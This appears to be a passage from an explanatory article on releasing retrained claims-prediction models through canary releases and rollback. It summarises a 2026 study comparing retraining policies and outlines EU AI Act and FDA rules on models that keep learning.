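Silent running can't show how reviewers will respond to the candidate's proposals, or whether fraudsters will find its weaknesses. To learn that, the insurer has to use the candidate's proposals on some claims. In a limited release, often called a canary release, it might let the candidate handle claims from a random 5% of policyholders for a month. Assigning policyholders rather than single claims prevents one customer from getting decisions from two models.

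A limited release is good at detecting large failures. It would cover about 1,700 claims in that month, of which the candidate might pay 1,300 automatically. If the candidate's error rate had jumped from 5% to 15%, auditing 100 of those payments would usually reveal it. But reliably distinguishing an error rate of 6% from one of 5% would take about 8,200 audited payments from each model. Small differences are easier to measure by scoring the same claims with both models and auditing the ones on which they disagree.

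Rollback means returning to the old model if the new one fails. The insurer has to keep the old model together with its threshold, calibration curve and exception rules, because nobody has tested the old model with the new threshold. It should also decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as more than 10 wrong payments in the first 100 audits, and who can order one at the weekend.

After a rollback, the insurer may have to reopen decisions the candidate made, and the log still contains labels that the candidate supplied or influenced. Engineers can use the model version recorded with each label to find these and remove or recheck them before the next retrain. The incumbent also still has the faults that made the insurer want to replace it, so claims under the new bicycle clause, for instance, may have to go back to reviewers.

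### Do these safeguards pay for themselves?

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that combines several of these safeguards in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*. The policy retrains the model only if a drift detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the recent training cases have labels, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there is an alarm but either of the other conditions is not met, it alerts a person and keeps the current model.

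Each retrained model then goes through a limited release. It handles a fifth of the cases until 300 of them have labels, and then all cases until 600 have labels. The policy rolls back if the new model does clearly worse than the old one or worse than always guessing the commonest label, or if the inputs are corrupted. To become the incumbent, the new model must also reach

z = (a − b) / √(a + b) ≥ 1,

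where a counts the cases that only the new model got right and b those that only the old model got right. With a = 60 and b = 45, z is 1.46 and the new model passes. This is a lenient test, which a model no better than the old one would pass about 16% of the time.

The team compared the policy with simpler ones on 13 data streams, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensor readings. Eight were real, and the team made the other five by adding drift or corruption to real data. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its actions, with the penalty for a retrain measured in prediction errors.

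When one retrain was counted as equal to one error, either a fixed schedule or retraining after every drift alarm gave the best result on every stream, apart from ties on one stream where nothing needed retraining. On four streams, the full policy beat the fixed schedule, the alarm-triggered policy and never retraining, but only when a retrain was counted as 41 to 1,013 errors on one stream, and 146 to 1,706, 162 to 1,984 and 237 to 961 errors on the others. Frequent retraining was worthwhile below each range, and never retraining was best above it.

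The insurer retrains every 100,000 cases, while the schedule in the study retrained every 2,700. Each of the insurer's retrains costs as much as 200 wrong payments, which falls inside three of the ranges, but adjusted for the difference in frequency, that is equivalent to about five errors per retrain in the study. At that cost, the fixed schedule beat the full policy on 12 of the 13 streams.

The limited release often made results worse. With each retrain counted as one error, removing the limited release improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams and worsened it on one. This also removed rollback, which could happen only during a limited release. Adding a limited release to the alarm-triggered policy made that policy worse on 11 streams, because it rejected many new models that would have done better than the old ones. It also did not reliably prevent the worst failures, since it reduced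 the largest drop in accuracy on only six streams.

Sadeghian and colleagues also tested rollback in the situation they had designed it for, where subtly corrupted inputs spoil a retrain. In 22 of 30 runs, the policy rolled back after the corruption began. But it still made about 26,000 fewer correct predictions than the alarm-triggered policy on a stream of 539,000 flights.

It did avoid unnecessary retrains. On the five streams with added drift or corruption, it retrained before the change occurred between an eighth and a third as often as the alarm-triggered policy. This would matter to an organisation where a committee must approve every release.

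These results show that rejecting or delaying a good candidate gives up some of the improvement it would have brought. If the insurer's candidate would save $60,000 a quarter, a four-week delay costs about $18,000. But the results don't show that the insurer should release candidates unchecked. The study judged new models on a few hundred live cases, so many rejections were probably due to chance. The insurer can test on thousands of past claims first. The study also treated every error as equally serious and simulated the limited release. Twelve of the streams came from only five original datasets, and one of the policy's wins became a loss with a different kind of model.

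### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's *AI Act* covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such loops with appropriate measures. The article does not prescribe an audit sample or any other method. It also does not specify whether these rules cover a model that engineers retrain offline every quarter, though such a model carries the same risk.

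These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. Its recitals give late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not property claims, so the lender would probably have to comply and the bicycle insurer would not.

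The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for updating medical devices that use AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises manufacturers to describe their planned changes, how they will develop, validate and release them, and the changes' possible effects. The FDA reviews this plan when it first assesses the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

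For a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients, such a plan might allow a retrain every quarter on the same inputs. It could require each candidate to detect at least 90% of deteriorations in a test set never used for training, and to perform no more than two percentage points worse than before for any age group. It could also specify when the hospital must return to the old model. Adding laboratory results as an input would fall outside the plan. The guidance is a recommendation, and few manufacturers seem to have retrained their devices so far. Bilionis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues as evidence that few approved AI devices have any reported retraining after release.
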